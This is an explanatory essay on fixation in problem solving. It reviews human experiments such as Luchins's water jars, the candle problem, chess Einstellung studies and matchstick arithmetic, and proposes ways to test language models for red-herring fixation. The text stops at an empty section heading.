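# Do Language Models Show Fixation Effects on Deliberately Misleading Problems?

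## What fixation is and how to test a language model for it

In the psychology of problem solving, fixation means getting stuck on a wrong idea. An item from the Remote Associates Test, a creativity test that the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick published in 1962, shows how it can happen. The solver sees *tennis*, *same* and *head* and has to find a fourth word that connects with each of them. The answer is *match*. Salvi, Costantini and colleagues explain in *Validation of Italian rebus puzzles and compound remote associate problems* (2015) that the connections differ in kind, since *tennis match* and *match head* are compounds, while *same* and *match* can be synonyms.

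Now suppose the solver reads *tennis* and quickly thinks of *ball*, because tennis balls are familiar. *Ball* has no useful link to *same*, so the solver should drop it, but instead tries *same ball*, then *head ball*, then looks back at *tennis* and thinks of *ball* again. Time runs out before the solver thinks of *match*, a word the solver already knows and might well have found if *ball* had not kept coming to mind.

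Psychologists began studying failures of this sort in the laboratory in the early twentieth century, as Smith, Wiley and Salvi recount in *The Emergence of Insight Research*. Similar research on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is much newer. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested several models on word puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, and even the best did far worse than the show's contestants. The paper's title attributes this failure to fixation, but a low score alone cannot establish the cause.

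### The main terms

*Old Problems in New Contexts* (Smith and Beda, 2019) defines fixation broadly as a block that impedes problem solving. A narrower definition works better for experiments. Fixation is persisting with a wrong idea that blocks a better one the solver could otherwise reach. The solver must be able to reach the better idea because missing knowledge can produce the same wrong answer. Someone who does not know that a match has a head may also answer *ball*, but removing *ball* would not supply that knowledge.

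A red herring is material in or before a problem that suggests a wrong answer. The lure is the wrong answer that a misleading problem suggests. If an experimenter shows people the pair *tennis–ball* before the puzzle, the pair is the red herring and *ball* is the lure.

Smith and Beda count several phenomena as types of fixation. One is mental set, also called *Einstellung*, in which earlier success with a method leads someone to keep using it on problems where it is worse or fails. A person who has just done five sums by a long method may use it again on a sixth that needs only one subtraction. Another is functional fixedness, the failure to see an unusual use for an object because its usual use is in mind, as when someone who needs a small shelf overlooks a box because it is full of tacks.

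Insight is reaching a solution by seeing the problem in a new way, often suddenly. According to Salvi and colleagues, people who solve a problem this way have no sense of getting closer beforehand, are surprised when the answer arrives, and are immediately confident that it fits. Psychologists use the term *restructuring* for a change in how a solver represents the problem, and many of them think this change produces insight. In the puzzle above, the solver might stop reading *head* as a body part and read it as the tip of something.

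### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes whole answers by picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which developers set by training. They run the model over an enormous body of text, the training data, and gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts that text well. They then train it further, with examples of good answers or rewards for them, to turn it into a usable assistant. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed.

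The context is the text available to the model while it writes: the question, any instructions, the earlier conversation and the answer so far. Each new conversation starts with a new context, so a puzzle from yesterday's conversation does not affect today's answer unless the software copies something from the old context into the new one.

The program can pick the next word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question may get different answers. Researchers therefore use repeated sampling, asking a model the same question many times in separate conversations. A single run cannot distinguish a model that answers *ball* in 19 runs out of 20 from one that does so in 3. To make their results reproducible, Alavi Naeini and colleagues switched off the randomness (a setting known as temperature zero) for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models they tested. With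 this setting, researchers can see the model's most probable answer but not how probable the right one was. They also ran their smaller models with the words of each puzzle in 16 different random orders, but did not do this with the OpenAI models because of the cost.

Many current models also offer extended reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out a long chain of working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. This mode matters here because fixation involves *persisting* with an idea, and a model that writes several pages has more opportunity to abandon its first idea than one that replies at once. A reader of the trace can often see whether the model considered the lure early and then dropped it or kept returning to it, though the trace may not show everything that produced the answer.

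### Where lures come from

Some lures come from long experience. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, used an adapted version of Mednick's task in three experiments on people with specialist knowledge. Such knowledge usually helps by directing the search for an answer to a promising area, but it can keep the expert searching there when the answer lies elsewhere. Ordinary reading also forms habits that can mislead. Salvi and colleagues give the example of a rebus, a puzzle in which the look of the letters stands for part of a phrase, such as *brother* in large type for "big brother". Readers are slow to see the answer because they have spent years ignoring the size of letters.

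Training data is a language model's counterpart to long experience. If a riddle appears there thousands of times with the same answer, that answer becomes a highly probable continuation of any text that resembles the riddle, including a version with changed facts.

Other lures come from material the solver has just seen. Smith and Beda had students memorise words associated with the words of an upcoming puzzle but not with its solution. For the puzzle *luck, belly, pie*, where the answer is *pot*, the memorised words were *fortune*, *fat* and *chart*. The students learned them alongside a photograph of a place, and the same photograph then appeared behind the puzzle. They solved 42% of the problems in one experiment and 44% in another, compared with a published norm of 60%.

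For a model, recent material means earlier text in the context, such as worked examples that precede the question. Alavi Naeini and colleagues included solved puzzles in some of their prompts and found that going from one example to ten did not improve how the models grouped words. They suggest that similar-looking words in the examples may have acted as red herrings. Another possible explanation they give is that one example may be enough to show the answer format, and more examples add little because every puzzle needs different knowledge.

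Researchers are still studying whether people overcome the two sorts of lure in the same way. Smith and colleagues introduce work by Rebecca Koppel, Tim George and Jennifer Wiley that compares fixation from expert knowledge with fixation induced by an experimenter. Both made people worse at completing words with missing letters. With a language model, a researcher can delete a paragraph from the context and run the question again within seconds, but removing a riddle from the training data would mean retraining the model. Experiments on text in the context can therefore be much cleaner than experiments on what the model learned in training.

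A lure can also come from a prominent detail in the problem itself. In the *Only Connect* puzzles, contestants sort 16 words into four groups of four. One puzzle that Alavi Naeini and colleagues reproduce contains *Churchill*, *Marx* and *Castro*, and a solver who sees those names together will look for a fourth historical figure. The puzzle has no such group. *Castro* belongs with *Canal Street* and *Darlinghurst* because all three are names of gay villages. This lure also depends on past experience, since *Churchill*, *Marx* and *Castro* stand out only to a solver who has often seen them as the names of famous men.

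### Four tests for fixation

People and models fail at problems for many reasons besides fixation. Salvi and colleagues note that on most sets of short puzzles like Mednick's, people solve about half within 30 seconds and a third within 15, even when no one is trying to mislead them. Four tests help distinguish fixation from ordinary failure.

*Accuracy is lower than on a matched version without the lure.* Testing this requires a matched pair, two versions of a problem that are as alike as possible except that only one contains the lure. For *tennis, same, head*, half of the solvers might first read a list that includes *ball*, and the other half a list of the same length that includes *spoon*. Good matching is difficult. The 60% norm that Smith and Beda cite came from other people in an earlier study, so differences between the groups or the procedures may account for part of the gap. Alavi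 Naeini and colleagues made one set of puzzles with fewer red herrings and another with none, and the models' scores rose steeply. But they built the set without red herrings from a database of synonyms and categories, which also removed the obscure British trivia and would have made the puzzles easier in any case.

*Errors go to the lure.* If *ball* is blocking *match*, wrong answers should cluster on *ball* rather than scatter over *racket*, *court* and *start*. The right comparison is again the version without the trap, because some wrong answers are common even there. Many errors lower the score but have nothing to do with a lure. Among the groups of words that GPT-4 proposed in its best run on the *Only Connect* puzzles, Alavi Naeini and colleagues found that 4.4% had the wrong format and 6.6% contained words that were not in the puzzle. This test is easier to apply to models than to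 people, because models nearly always give some answer, while a person who is stuck may write nothing, and a blank does not show which idea was in the way.

*The solver has the knowledge it needs.* Someone who does not know the right answer has to guess, and the lure is often the best guess available, so errors go to the lure even though it did not block the right answer. Salvi and colleagues guarded against this when they designed their rebus puzzles. Before testing, 29 Italian students rated how often they had heard each of 109 candidate solution phrases, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (often), and the researchers kept only phrases with an average above 3. With a model, a researcher can ask what people call the tip of a match, but should do so in a separate conversation, because in the same one the question would act as a hint. Lack of knowledge is a serious rival explanation for the *Only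 Connect* results, where the groups include professional snooker players and female DJs on BBC Radio 1. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suspect that models with more American knowledge were at a disadvantage.

*The effect grows with the strength of the lure.* Alavi Naeini and colleagues take from psychology the hypothesis that a red herring does more harm the more easily it comes to mind, and that repetition and a familiar setting both make it come to mind more easily. Smith and Beda describe an earlier experiment in which fixation was stronger when the puzzle appeared with the same photograph that people had seen with the misleading words. To test a model, one could put the pair *tennis–ball* into the context once, five times or twenty times and compare the error rates. Twenty repetitions also make the prompt longer and stranger, so the test needs a control with the same number of neutral pairs,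 which should cause fewer errors. An error rate that rises with repetition is good evidence that the lure itself causes the errors. The result is harder to interpret if the rate stays flat, because a very strong lure can also be obvious enough for a solver to recognise and set aside.

A wrong answer alone doesn't pass any of these tests. Suppose a model answers *ball* to *tennis, same, head*. We don't yet know whether it would have found *match* without the red herring. One error is not a pattern, and the model might also answer *ball* to a version with no trap. It may not connect *match* with *head*. Looking for a trend would also require more than one strength of lure. The wrong answer is still a reason to run the tests, ideally on many problems with repeated sampling on each.

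### Behaviour and cause

A model is fixated, in this sense, if under certain conditions it keeps giving the lure when it could have given a better answer. This definition covers only the model's behaviour, and the cause may or may not resemble the cause of human fixation. Psychologists explain much of human fixation by memory. The wrong answer comes to mind so readily that it blocks the right one. According to the theory Smith and Beda defend, people recover once they forget the wrong answer or meet the problem in a new setting.

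A language model might produce the same pattern of errors for a different reason, such as one continuation being overwhelmingly common in its training data. It also does not forget as people do, since earlier text normally stays in its context word for word. In Smith and Beda's experiments, students solved more of the puzzles they had initially failed when they retried them after two or three minutes than when they retried them almost immediately. The same pause would not help a model whose context had not changed.

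## How experiments produce fixation in people

The best-known way to produce fixation in a laboratory is to let people succeed with one method until they stop looking for others. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins did this with arithmetic problems about jars of water, in experiments published in 1942. Later researchers have produced fixation with everyday objects and misleading words, and some have recruited experts, whose own knowledge leads them to the wrong idea.

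### Luchins's water jars

The solver imagines three unmarked jars of known size and an unlimited supply of water, and has to measure out a given amount. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people five problems in a row that this method, B − A − 2C, solves.

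The next two problems, called "critical" problems, can be solved by the long method or by a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, both B − A − 2C (49 − 23 − 6) and A − C (23 − 3) work. An "extinction" problem came next, in which the long method fails. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives 25.

According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), more than 80% of the participants kept to the long method on the critical problems, and 64% failed the extinction problem. Only 5% of a control group that skipped the five training problems failed the extinction problem.

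Failures on the extinction problem are much better evidence of fixation than long solutions to the critical problems. Someone who uses the long method on a critical problem gets the right answer and may see no reason to look for a shorter method. On the extinction problem, the long method gives a wrong answer, and nearly everyone in the control group, which doesn't get the training, finds the right one.

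Luchins also warned some of the schoolchildren in his experiments by having them write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the critical problems. More than half of them used the short method from then on. Some children thought the phrase was just a few more words to remember.

Many researchers have since replicated the basic result, but one replication shows that it has a limit. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 American undergraduates between 0 and 40 training problems. Everyone then did two critical problems, followed by an extinction problem and two more critical problems. The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded at each stage.

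| Number of training problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both of the first critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both of the last critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, a single training problem was enough to stop most students from using the shortcut. But after five training problems, the number Luchins used, every student solved the extinction problem, which 64% of Luchins's participants had failed. Failures became common only after 20 or 40 training problems. The two studies may differ because of their participants, since Luchins tested many schoolchildren, while Crooks and McNeil tested students at a private university and excluded 16 people who already knew the puzzle. So adults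 easily form the habit of using the long method, but they seem to need much more practice before they become unable to abandon it when it fails.

Luchins had said that adding training problems after the first made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil point out that he never gave systematic evidence. Their own data suggest that fixation grows with the strength of the habit, as it should if the habit is the cause. But the evidence on the extinction problem is fairly weak. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, and the downward trend only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). No group solved 40 problems by a variety of methods, so some of those who failed after 40 may have been tired or bored rather than fixated.

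### The candle problem

In the water-jar experiments, people learn the misleading method during the session, but the psychologist Karl Duncker used a habit that people already had. He gave them a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to attach the candle to a wall so that wax would not drip on the table below. Many tried to tack the candle to the wall or stick it there with melted wax, but neither works. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Duncker attributed this difficulty to functional fixedness, meaning that people saw the box as a container for tacks and did not think of using it as a shelf.

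Duncker could test this explanation by taking the tacks out of the box beforehand. The solver then has the same objects, but the box is no longer serving as a container. When R. E. Adamson repeated Duncker's experiment in 1952, people who received the empty box were about twice as likely to solve the problem. Both versions require the same knowledge, so ignorance cannot explain the difference.

A less interesting explanation is that people overlook a full box because they see "a box of tacks" as one thing. In 2003, Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave Stanford students a written version of the problem, and 23% solved it. When the researchers underlined phrases such as "box of matches", 55% solved it, and when they underlined only the nouns, 47% did. They got similar results when they underlined every noun except "box", which suggests that this small change in presentation helped by changing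 how students read the whole list of objects, not just by drawing attention to the box.

Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz (1951) avoided this difficulty with a different problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie something heavy to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. The only heavy objects in the room were an electrical switch and an electrical relay. Beforehand, one group had wired a circuit using the relay, and another had wired one using the switch. Everyone in the relay group chose the switch as the weight, and most of the switch group chose the relay. Engineering students who had done neither task used the two objects about equally. Since the two trained groups avoided opposite objects, their choices can't be explained by one object being a better weight. Participants said the object they had picked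 was obviously more suitable, apparently without realising that the earlier task had influenced them. Because they still solved the problem, the experiment shows that recent use makes an object less likely to come to mind, but not that people get stuck.

If functional fixedness comes from learning what things are for, young children should show less of it. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter found in 2000 that seven-year-olds showed it but five-year-olds did not. German and Clark Barrett later tested the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who own few manufactured objects and often use them for several purposes. They were still slower to choose the object they needed when the experimenters first showed them its usual function, although in one of two tasks they took no longer to solve the whole problem.

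### Misleading words and the retrieval account

Word puzzles let an experimenter choose which wrong ideas people will have in mind. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship did this in 1991 with remote associates, the three-word puzzles introduced earlier. For *ship*, *outer* and *crawl*, the answer is *space*. Some people also saw *ocean* beside *ship*, *inner* beside *outer* and *floor* beside *crawl*. Each added word goes naturally with its neighbour, but none leads to *space*. People who saw such misleading words solved fewer puzzles than people who did not.

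Smith attributes this to memory, since words that have recently been in mind are easier to retrieve. When the solver thinks of *ship*, *ocean* comes back first. Retrieving it makes it even easier to retrieve, so the next attempt is likely to produce *ocean* again. The solver knows the phrase *outer space* but cannot retrieve it.

Ordinary recall can fail in a similar way. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a 1968 experiment in which people tried to list the American states. They recalled fewer states if the experimenter had given them some state names as examples. The examples were correct, but they still interfered with recall of the other states.

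The retrieval account predicts that the better people remember misleading words, the more those words will block the answer. Zsolt Beda and Smith took up this prediction in 2018. It fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that fixation was stronger when a puzzle appeared with the same photograph as the misleading words, since a familiar setting helps people remember. The finding also helps answer a possible objection to the 1991 design, that people took the words printed beside a puzzle for clues and wasted time trying to use them. People seem less likely to take a familiar background photograph for a clue, since it is unrelated to the answer.

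Examples can have the same effect on open-ended tasks. David Jansson and Smith reported in 1991 that designers who saw a sample design before they began tended to copy its features, including its faults, which they called *design fixation*. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found the same effect in 2005 among students with no design training, using tasks such as inventing a spill-proof coffee cup.

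### What experts already know

Knowledge built up over years might block answers more firmly than a word learned ten minutes ago. Jennifer Wiley's 1998 experiments tested this with people who knew a lot about baseball. In one kind of puzzle, the solver looks for a word that forms a phrase with each of three others. For *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, the answer is *glass*. A baseball fan is likely to think of *home plate*, and *home* also fits *broken*, but it doesn't fit *shot*. People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles like this, where baseball suggested a wrong answer.

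Bilalić and colleagues accept the result but object to the conclusion that expertise makes people inflexible. They argue that Wiley's participants were experts in baseball but were tested on a word puzzle, where that knowledge was no use. They make the same objection to a 1995 study by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, who found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. Ross Vasta and colleagues repeated that study in 1997 with better controls and found instead that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

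Chess lets researchers test experts in their own field, and the rating system measures their skill precisely. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma showed that a familiar winning sequence can keep players from seeing a better one. When both were available, players chose the better one only 11% of the time. When Saariluoma moved a single piece so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, a matched group found the better one 69% of the time. But each group had only six players, and most were not especially strong.

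In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position with two winning sequences and asked them to find the shortest. The more familiar sequence was a smothered mate, a five-move win taught to all young players, in which the player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks the king's escape. The other win took only three moves but was less well known. Players had unlimited time and thought aloud. All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move win got a second position, identical except for the placement of one bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win intact.

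All six Grand Masters found the shorter win in the first position, as did half of the International Masters, who rank just below them. Only two of the 11 Masters found it, and none of the 11 Candidate Masters did. Yet every player who went on to the second position found the three-move win there, so they were all able to see it.

The researchers also gave the second position to weaker club players, to work out how far the familiar solution had lowered the experts' effective skill. Masters are four standard deviations above the average rated player. With the smothered mate on the board, they did about as well (18%) as players one standard deviation above average did without it (13%). Comparisons at the other levels gave a similar gap of about three standard deviations, and in a real game a player that much weaker would have almost no chance.

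This experiment meets most of the conditions for showing fixation. It uses a closely matched pair of positions, the players who failed all gave the familiar solution, and the second position shows that they could find the better one. Its main weakness is that it rests on one position and small groups. Players also reached the second position after studying the first, which seems to have slowed them rather than helped them. They took 78 seconds on average to find the three-move win, against 37 seconds for a similar group who had never seen the first position. The researchers found gaps of about the same size in further experiments that used other positions and asked simply for the best move.

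The players may still have hardly tried to find a second solution once they had a good one. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the same researchers tested this by recording the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. These players also found the smothered mate, said that they were looking for something shorter, and failed to find it. While searching, they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. The researchers conclude that a familiar idea directs people's attention, without their knowledge, towards whatever fits it, and that what they then notice makes the idea look even better.

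This account attributes the block partly to what people look at, whereas Smith's attributes it to what they can retrieve from memory. Both accounts can be true, since a chess player has to notice the right squares before recalling the right move. Attention also seems to be misdirected in the water-jar task. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention disorders, describes recordings of people thinking aloud as they searched for another method. They kept starting their calculations with the wrong jar.

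Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking result when the familiar move was good but not the best. Players who chose that move kept looking at it throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices rejected it. This suggests that people fixate most on a wrong idea when it nearly works.

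More knowledge made people worse at Wiley's puzzles but better at escaping the smothered mate. The likely reason is that knowing more about baseball strengthens *home* but not *glass*, whereas a Grand Master knows the smothered mate at least as well as a Candidate Master does and has also seen far more of the uncommon patterns. According to Bilalić and colleagues, this lets the better move come to mind in the few seconds players spend checking. After spotting the smothered mate, the Grand Masters typically found the shorter win in about seven seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after eight or nine.

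### Is a mental set a sensible saving of effort?

Some psychologists think these experiments can unfairly make people look foolish. A method that has worked five times will probably work a sixth time, and looking for a better one takes effort. Suppose the long water-jar method takes ten seconds, the short one takes four, and looking for a shortcut takes five. If the search succeeds half the time, it saves three seconds on average but takes five, so a sensible person would keep using the long method.

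Shulman (1951) raised this objection in a master's thesis at McGill University, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*. People who have practised the long method can finish a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably need longer to stop and discover the short one.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, turned the idea into a mathematical model and compared it with data they reconstructed from Luchins's thesis. The model starts with a preference for each method, based on how well it has worked so far. It can move away from these preferences to get a better result, but this takes time, so it has to balance the two. In an earlier version of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2021) explain that the model assumes people avoid physical effort, avoid mental effort, and learn from the problems they meet. The model reproduced every effect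 that Luchins reported only when it included all three assumptions.

Similar reasoning may apply to functional fixedness. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies of planning, with 377 and 294 adults. It models people as avoiding both complicated representations of a task and switching between representations. This model explained the participants' good and bad choices and how long they took.

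If people keep using the long method to save effort, they should drop it when it has a clear downside. Malter tested this in *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving* with 104 students, who had to imagine measuring out flu vaccine at a clinic. Students working under time pressure showed the set effect on 54% of the test problems. Among students with a limited supply of vaccine, for whom every wasteful solution used up vaccine they needed, the figure was 32%, and it fell to 17% when they also saw scale drawings of the containers. This supports the effort-saving view, but Malter had told the students with limited vaccine that it would be exactly enough if they used the most economical solutions, which is a strong hint that such solutions exist.

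The effect of time pressure also fits this explanation, because people have less time to search for another method. Luchins once told a class of schoolchildren that the test was timed, that their principal would see the results and that it would affect their grades. In this class, 98% of the children kept to the long method and 97% failed the extinction problem, compared with 70% and 58% under ordinary conditions. But some of the children were in tears, so distress may have affected the results as much as any weighing of time against effort.

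Shulman's own experiment is harder to explain as effort-saving. He replaced the jars with paper mazes, which 22 students traced while watching their hand in a mirror. The work was slow and frustrating, and some students took up to ten minutes on the first maze. In six training mazes, only a long zigzag path led to the goal. Then a short, straight path opened that took a few seconds to trace. Anyone who wanted to save effort should have taken it, yet 20 of the 22 followed the zigzag on the first such maze and 19 on the second. In the next maze, Shulman blocked the zigzag, but 15 students still set off along it. Most of them drew through the barrier without seeing it.

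Afterwards the students were amazed to have missed the short path. Shulman thinks they had become so absorbed in controlling the pencil that they no longer looked at the maze as a whole. The two who took the short path at once had paused to inspect each maze before starting. A defender of the effort-saving view could say it was reasonable not to try the straight path again, since it had been a dead end six times running and the instructions counted every wrong turning as an error. That could explain why the students did not check the straight path, but it hardly explains why they drew through a barrier on the path they were tracing.

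The effort-saving view is therefore convincing for the critical water-jar problems, where the old method gives a correct answer with little extra effort. It is much less convincing for the extinction problem, because repeating a method that has already failed saves no effort, and the standard limit of two and a half minutes is plenty of time for a single subtraction. A model like Binz and Schulz's can still allow for such failures, because a strong enough preference for the old method may delay the new one until time runs out. On this view, the habit is worth having on average, even though it can block the answer to a particular problem.

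The chess players raise a different difficulty, because they did look for the shortest win, as the researchers had asked, and had no time limit. A wish to save effort might explain why they gave up after eight or nine seconds, but it does not explain why their eyes stayed on the wrong squares while they searched. They also could not easily have judged whether a longer search was worthwhile, because strong players greatly underestimate how much a familiar solution gets in the way. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 59% on average, but none of the Candidate Masters found it.

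## How people get past fixation: insight, breaks and warnings

The chess players who missed the three-move win found it once the researchers moved a bishop to rule out the familiar idea. Usually people have to get away from the wrong idea themselves, and psychologists disagree about how they do it. Some think people start to see the problem differently and so think of moves they had not considered. Others think people keep searching until they run out of promising wrong moves. A warning may also help. So may a break, perhaps because the wrong idea fades from memory.

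### Restructuring and matchstick arithmetic

The first view goes back to the Gestalt psychologists, a mainly German school of the early twentieth century to which Duncker belonged. They gave little detail about how people restructure a problem, and in 1992 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed an explanation. In Ohlsson's account, past experience shapes how people first represent a problem, which limits the moves that come to mind. If none works, people reach an impasse, where they do not know what to do next. Repeated failure then changes the representation without any deliberate decision, and new moves come to mind.

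In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (1999), Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues tested this account with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver has to make true by moving one stick. Moving a stick from one number to another can't make III = III + III true. The solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, which changes the plus into a second equals sign and gives III = III = III.

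People who can read Roman numerals know that this statement is true, but two assumptions from school arithmetic keep them from thinking of it. One is that they may not change a plus sign. The other is that an equation should state the result of a calculation, so a line with two equals signs looks pointless. Ohlsson calls giving up such an assumption *constraint relaxation*. The researchers predicted that the more of the equation an assumption affects, the harder it is to give up. Changing a number should therefore be easiest, changing a sign harder, and accepting an equation with no calculation in it hardest.

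They also expected solvers to have trouble with shapes that people see as a single unit. XI = III + III becomes true if the solver slides one of the sticks in the X to make a V, giving VI = III + III. People easily see VII as a V and two I's, but they have little practice in seeing X as two sticks.

Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each problem, then did a second set of the same kinds of problems with different numbers. The table gives their median times in seconds.

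| Problem | Solution | What has to change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 | 33 |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and the plus sign | 155 | 38 |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign and the form of the equation | 300 (time limit) | 10 |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by taking the X apart | 140 | 42 |

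The first three kinds of problem were in the predicted order of difficulty, and more than half of the students ran out of time on the third. The X problem was also harder than the simplest kind, as predicted. The differences disappeared in the second set. The researchers take this to mean that once people give up an assumption, they don't return to it. But the researchers had told students the answer to any problem they failed, which makes the later success less impressive.

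A newer study avoids this difficulty. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, gave 189 adults in the United States five matchstick problems each and never revealed an answer. When all five needed the same kind of move, the estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. When each needed a different kind, the rate stayed between 32% and 39%. Participants solved 81% of the simplest kind of equation but only 19% of those that needed a second equals sign, which were again the hardest.

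Knoblich and colleagues' last experiment is the best evidence that particular assumptions cause the difficulty, because removing one assumption helped on the problem where it was in the way but hardly at all on another. Some students began with problems like VI = III = III, which are solved by turning an equals sign into a plus. All 16 of them solved this problem, and 94% later solved the ordinary version, which needs the opposite change. Of the 18 students who started with the ordinary version, only 61% solved it. Starting with two equals signs made little difference to the problem that requires taking the X apart, which 69% solved in that form and 61% in the ordinary one.

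### The nine-dot problem and ordinary search

The main rival view is that insight is ordinary search, and much of the argument has been about the nine-dot puzzle. The dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver must join them with four straight lines without lifting the pen or retracing a line. In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to a point one space beyond it. The second runs diagonally back through two dots to a point below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column, and the last runs diagonally from the top left dot to the bottom right. Fewer than 5% of people usually find a solution in the time allowed.

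The Gestalt explanation is that people see a square and do not think of drawing outside it. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this by telling people that they could. Kershaw and Ohlsson report in *Training for Insight* that the instruction worked only when combined with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the first line. Weisberg and Alba concluded that the difficulty comes from a lack of experience with this kind of problem, not from fixation.

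*Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of 40 people who said they had solved the nine-dot problem before. Sixteen of them failed to solve it again in two 30-second attempts, although 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the square. The problem is a popular example of fixation, but these results make it a rather poor one, because people who went outside the square should usually succeed if staying inside it were the only obstacle.

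Kershaw and Ohlsson think earlier researchers identified the wrong assumption. In their view, people are willing to draw outside the square but reluctant to turn a corner where there is no dot. They gave 30 students exercises that required such turns, or required lines to cross, and 63% then solved a variant of the nine-dot problem, compared with 37% of students with no training and 27% of students whose exercises had every turn on a dot. The result fits the restructuring account, but it would also fit Weisberg and Alba's, since the group that did best had practised the moves it needed.

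In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed that people search for a solution by choosing lines that cross many dots and checking whether they are on course to finish, which would explain why the wrong lines are so attractive. *What makes an insight problem?* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2003) gives the calculation. With nine dots and four lines, each line has to cross 2.25 dots on average, so a first line through three dots looks good. Six dots then remain for three lines, or two per line. A second line down the side of the square crosses two more, and so does a third along the bottom. The plan fails only at the fourth line, because no single line from the pen's position crosses both of the remaining dots. Someone who plans only a line or two ahead has no reason to try anything unusual before this point.

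This account makes some surprising predictions. MacGregor and his co-authors gave people the first line and found that they did better when it stayed inside the square than when it went outside. If the edge of the square were the obstacle, the outside line should have been the more useful hint. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues explain in *Modelling insight* that the inside line makes people run out of promising moves sooner, so they start looking for other kinds of move.

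Ormerod and colleagues used the same reasoning in a 2022 study. They asked some of their 136 participants to join the dots with only three lines, which is possible with a long zigzag whose lines meet at sharp angles well outside the square. Each line has to cross three dots, and ordinary lines fall short as soon as the first is in place. Solving the three-line version means breaking the supposed assumptions more severely, yet 35% of people solved it, compared with 12% for the four-line version. The researchers admit that three lines may also have helped by suggesting three rows of dots, which would make the square less noticeable.

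Matchstick problems give the opposite result. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006), in *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*, gave 120 people problems that needed two moves, one to change a number and one to change a sign. In IX = IV − III, changing IV to VI brings the two sides closer together, from 9 and 1 to 9 and 3. In IV = III − III, the necessary change, also IV to VI, moves them further apart, from 4 and 0 to 6 and 0. If people choose moves that seem to make progress, the second problem should be much harder. But whether the move brought the two sides closer had hardly any effect on how many people solved the problems, while the assumptions they had to give up had a strong effect.

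So apparent progress matters a great deal in the nine-dot problem but very little in matchstick arithmetic. The two views also partly overlap. A computer program that Ormerod, Rusconi and their co-authors based on the search account solves the nine-dot problem in fewer than 5% of runs, much as people do. It can solve the problem only because a second stage compares the lines drawn so far and allows longer ones, which already changes how the program represents the problem.

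Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon had combined search and restructuring in a similar way in 1990. In the problem they studied, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and people must work out whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. People try one arrangement after another, but none can work, because every domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. Kaplan and Simon argued that people find the proof by searching for a better description of the problem, helped by noticing what stays the same in every failed attempt, so ordinary search can bring about real restructuring.

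### Do solutions come suddenly?

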